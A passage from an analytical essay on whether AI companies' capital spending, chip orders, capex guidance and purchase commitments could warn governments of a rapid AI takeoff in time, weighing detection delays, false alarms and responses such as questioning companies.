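An earlier start also means smaller changes to detect. During a gradual boost, companies would probably raise their spending gradually, so no single quarter would look unusual. If spending growth rose to 120% a year, with noise of 0.08, a response would be finished in 32 months, within Forethought's five years. With noise of 0.12, an analyst would need 20 quarters of data, the whole five years.

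The loose test described above would have given a warning at the end of July 2026, nine months after METR says progress at Anthropic sped up and three months before METR published its findings. But the warning would have been right by accident, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup.

### Orders placed before the takeoff

Companies that expected a takeoff might order chips before it began, which could let the data catch even short takeoffs in time. Confirmation in quarterly reports and a prepared response together take 9.5 months from the date of the orders. Companies would therefore have to order nearly eight months before an eight-week takeoff, or about four to six months before one lasting 4 to 6 months. Such early orders are quite plausible, given how far ahead companies plan their data centers.

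Even if the data arrived in time, a jump in spending could be a false alarm. Suppose that ten out of 100 two-year periods end in a takeoff. Spending jumps early in five of those ten, and also jumps in 20 of the other 90 because of an ordinary boom. Only five of the 25 jumps, or 20%, would then precede a takeoff. If ordinary booms caused five jumps instead of 20, the share would be 50%.

These numbers are invented, but the four companies' combined capex shows the same pattern. Its two sharp rises before ChatGPT were related mainly to the pandemic and warehouses. A 20% chance of a takeoff would easily justify sending inspectors to ask what a company was doing with its computing power. Halting the industry's training runs on that evidence would be harder to justify, particularly if there had been a similar alarm the year before.

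Early orders may not appear as a jump. If investors gradually become more confident over several years, analysts will treat the resulting growth in capital spending as the normal trend.

### A takeoff that needs more chips

Another objection is that fast takeoffs may be impossible because experiments need more chips. A takeoff limited this way would probably last several years, and the spending data would reveal it in time.

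This is a good reason to expect the data to be useful for slow takeoffs. But even a takeoff that needs more chips could start with chips that companies have already ordered. Contracts that Alphabet had signed by the end of September 2026 require it to pay more within 12 months than its forecast capex for all of 2026. Some of that money is for things other than chips, but a good deal of new equipment is clearly on its way without any further decision. Companies can also move chips from customers to training. Capex could therefore stay on trend for the first year or more of the takeoff.

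The evidence that chips will limit progress soon is also weak. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. If METR is right, a shortage of chips would not slow a takeoff in 2027.

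### Forecasts that change overnight

A company can raise its capex guidance on its next earnings call, without waiting for deliveries or the end of a quarter. Calls are about three months apart, so the average wait is six weeks. If companies take two months to react, and the government acts on a single revised forecast with a month's delay, the response is ready after 4.5 months, compared with 11.5 months in the table. For a takeoff of 4 to 6 months, that would be between two weeks late and six weeks early.

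A company could even announce the change on the day it decided. The total delay would then be three months, which is short enough to catch any takeoff lasting 4 to 6 months, though a month too long for an eight-week one. But guidance is voluntary, and a company that had just made a breakthrough would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Anyone who acts on a single revision also risks being misled by it. Meta's guidance fell during the boom of 2023, and higher memory prices may explain much of the rise in the four companies' forecasts in April 2026. Purchase commitments are no more reliable, even when the change is large enough to pass any statistical test. Alphabet's more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, and no takeoff followed in the next five months.

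A government could still respond to a revised forecast by asking a company why it needs more chips. Asking would do little harm if the alarm were false, and the company should be able to answer within days. If the company had to answer and officials had some way to check what it said, they would learn more from the answer than from another two quarters of capex data.
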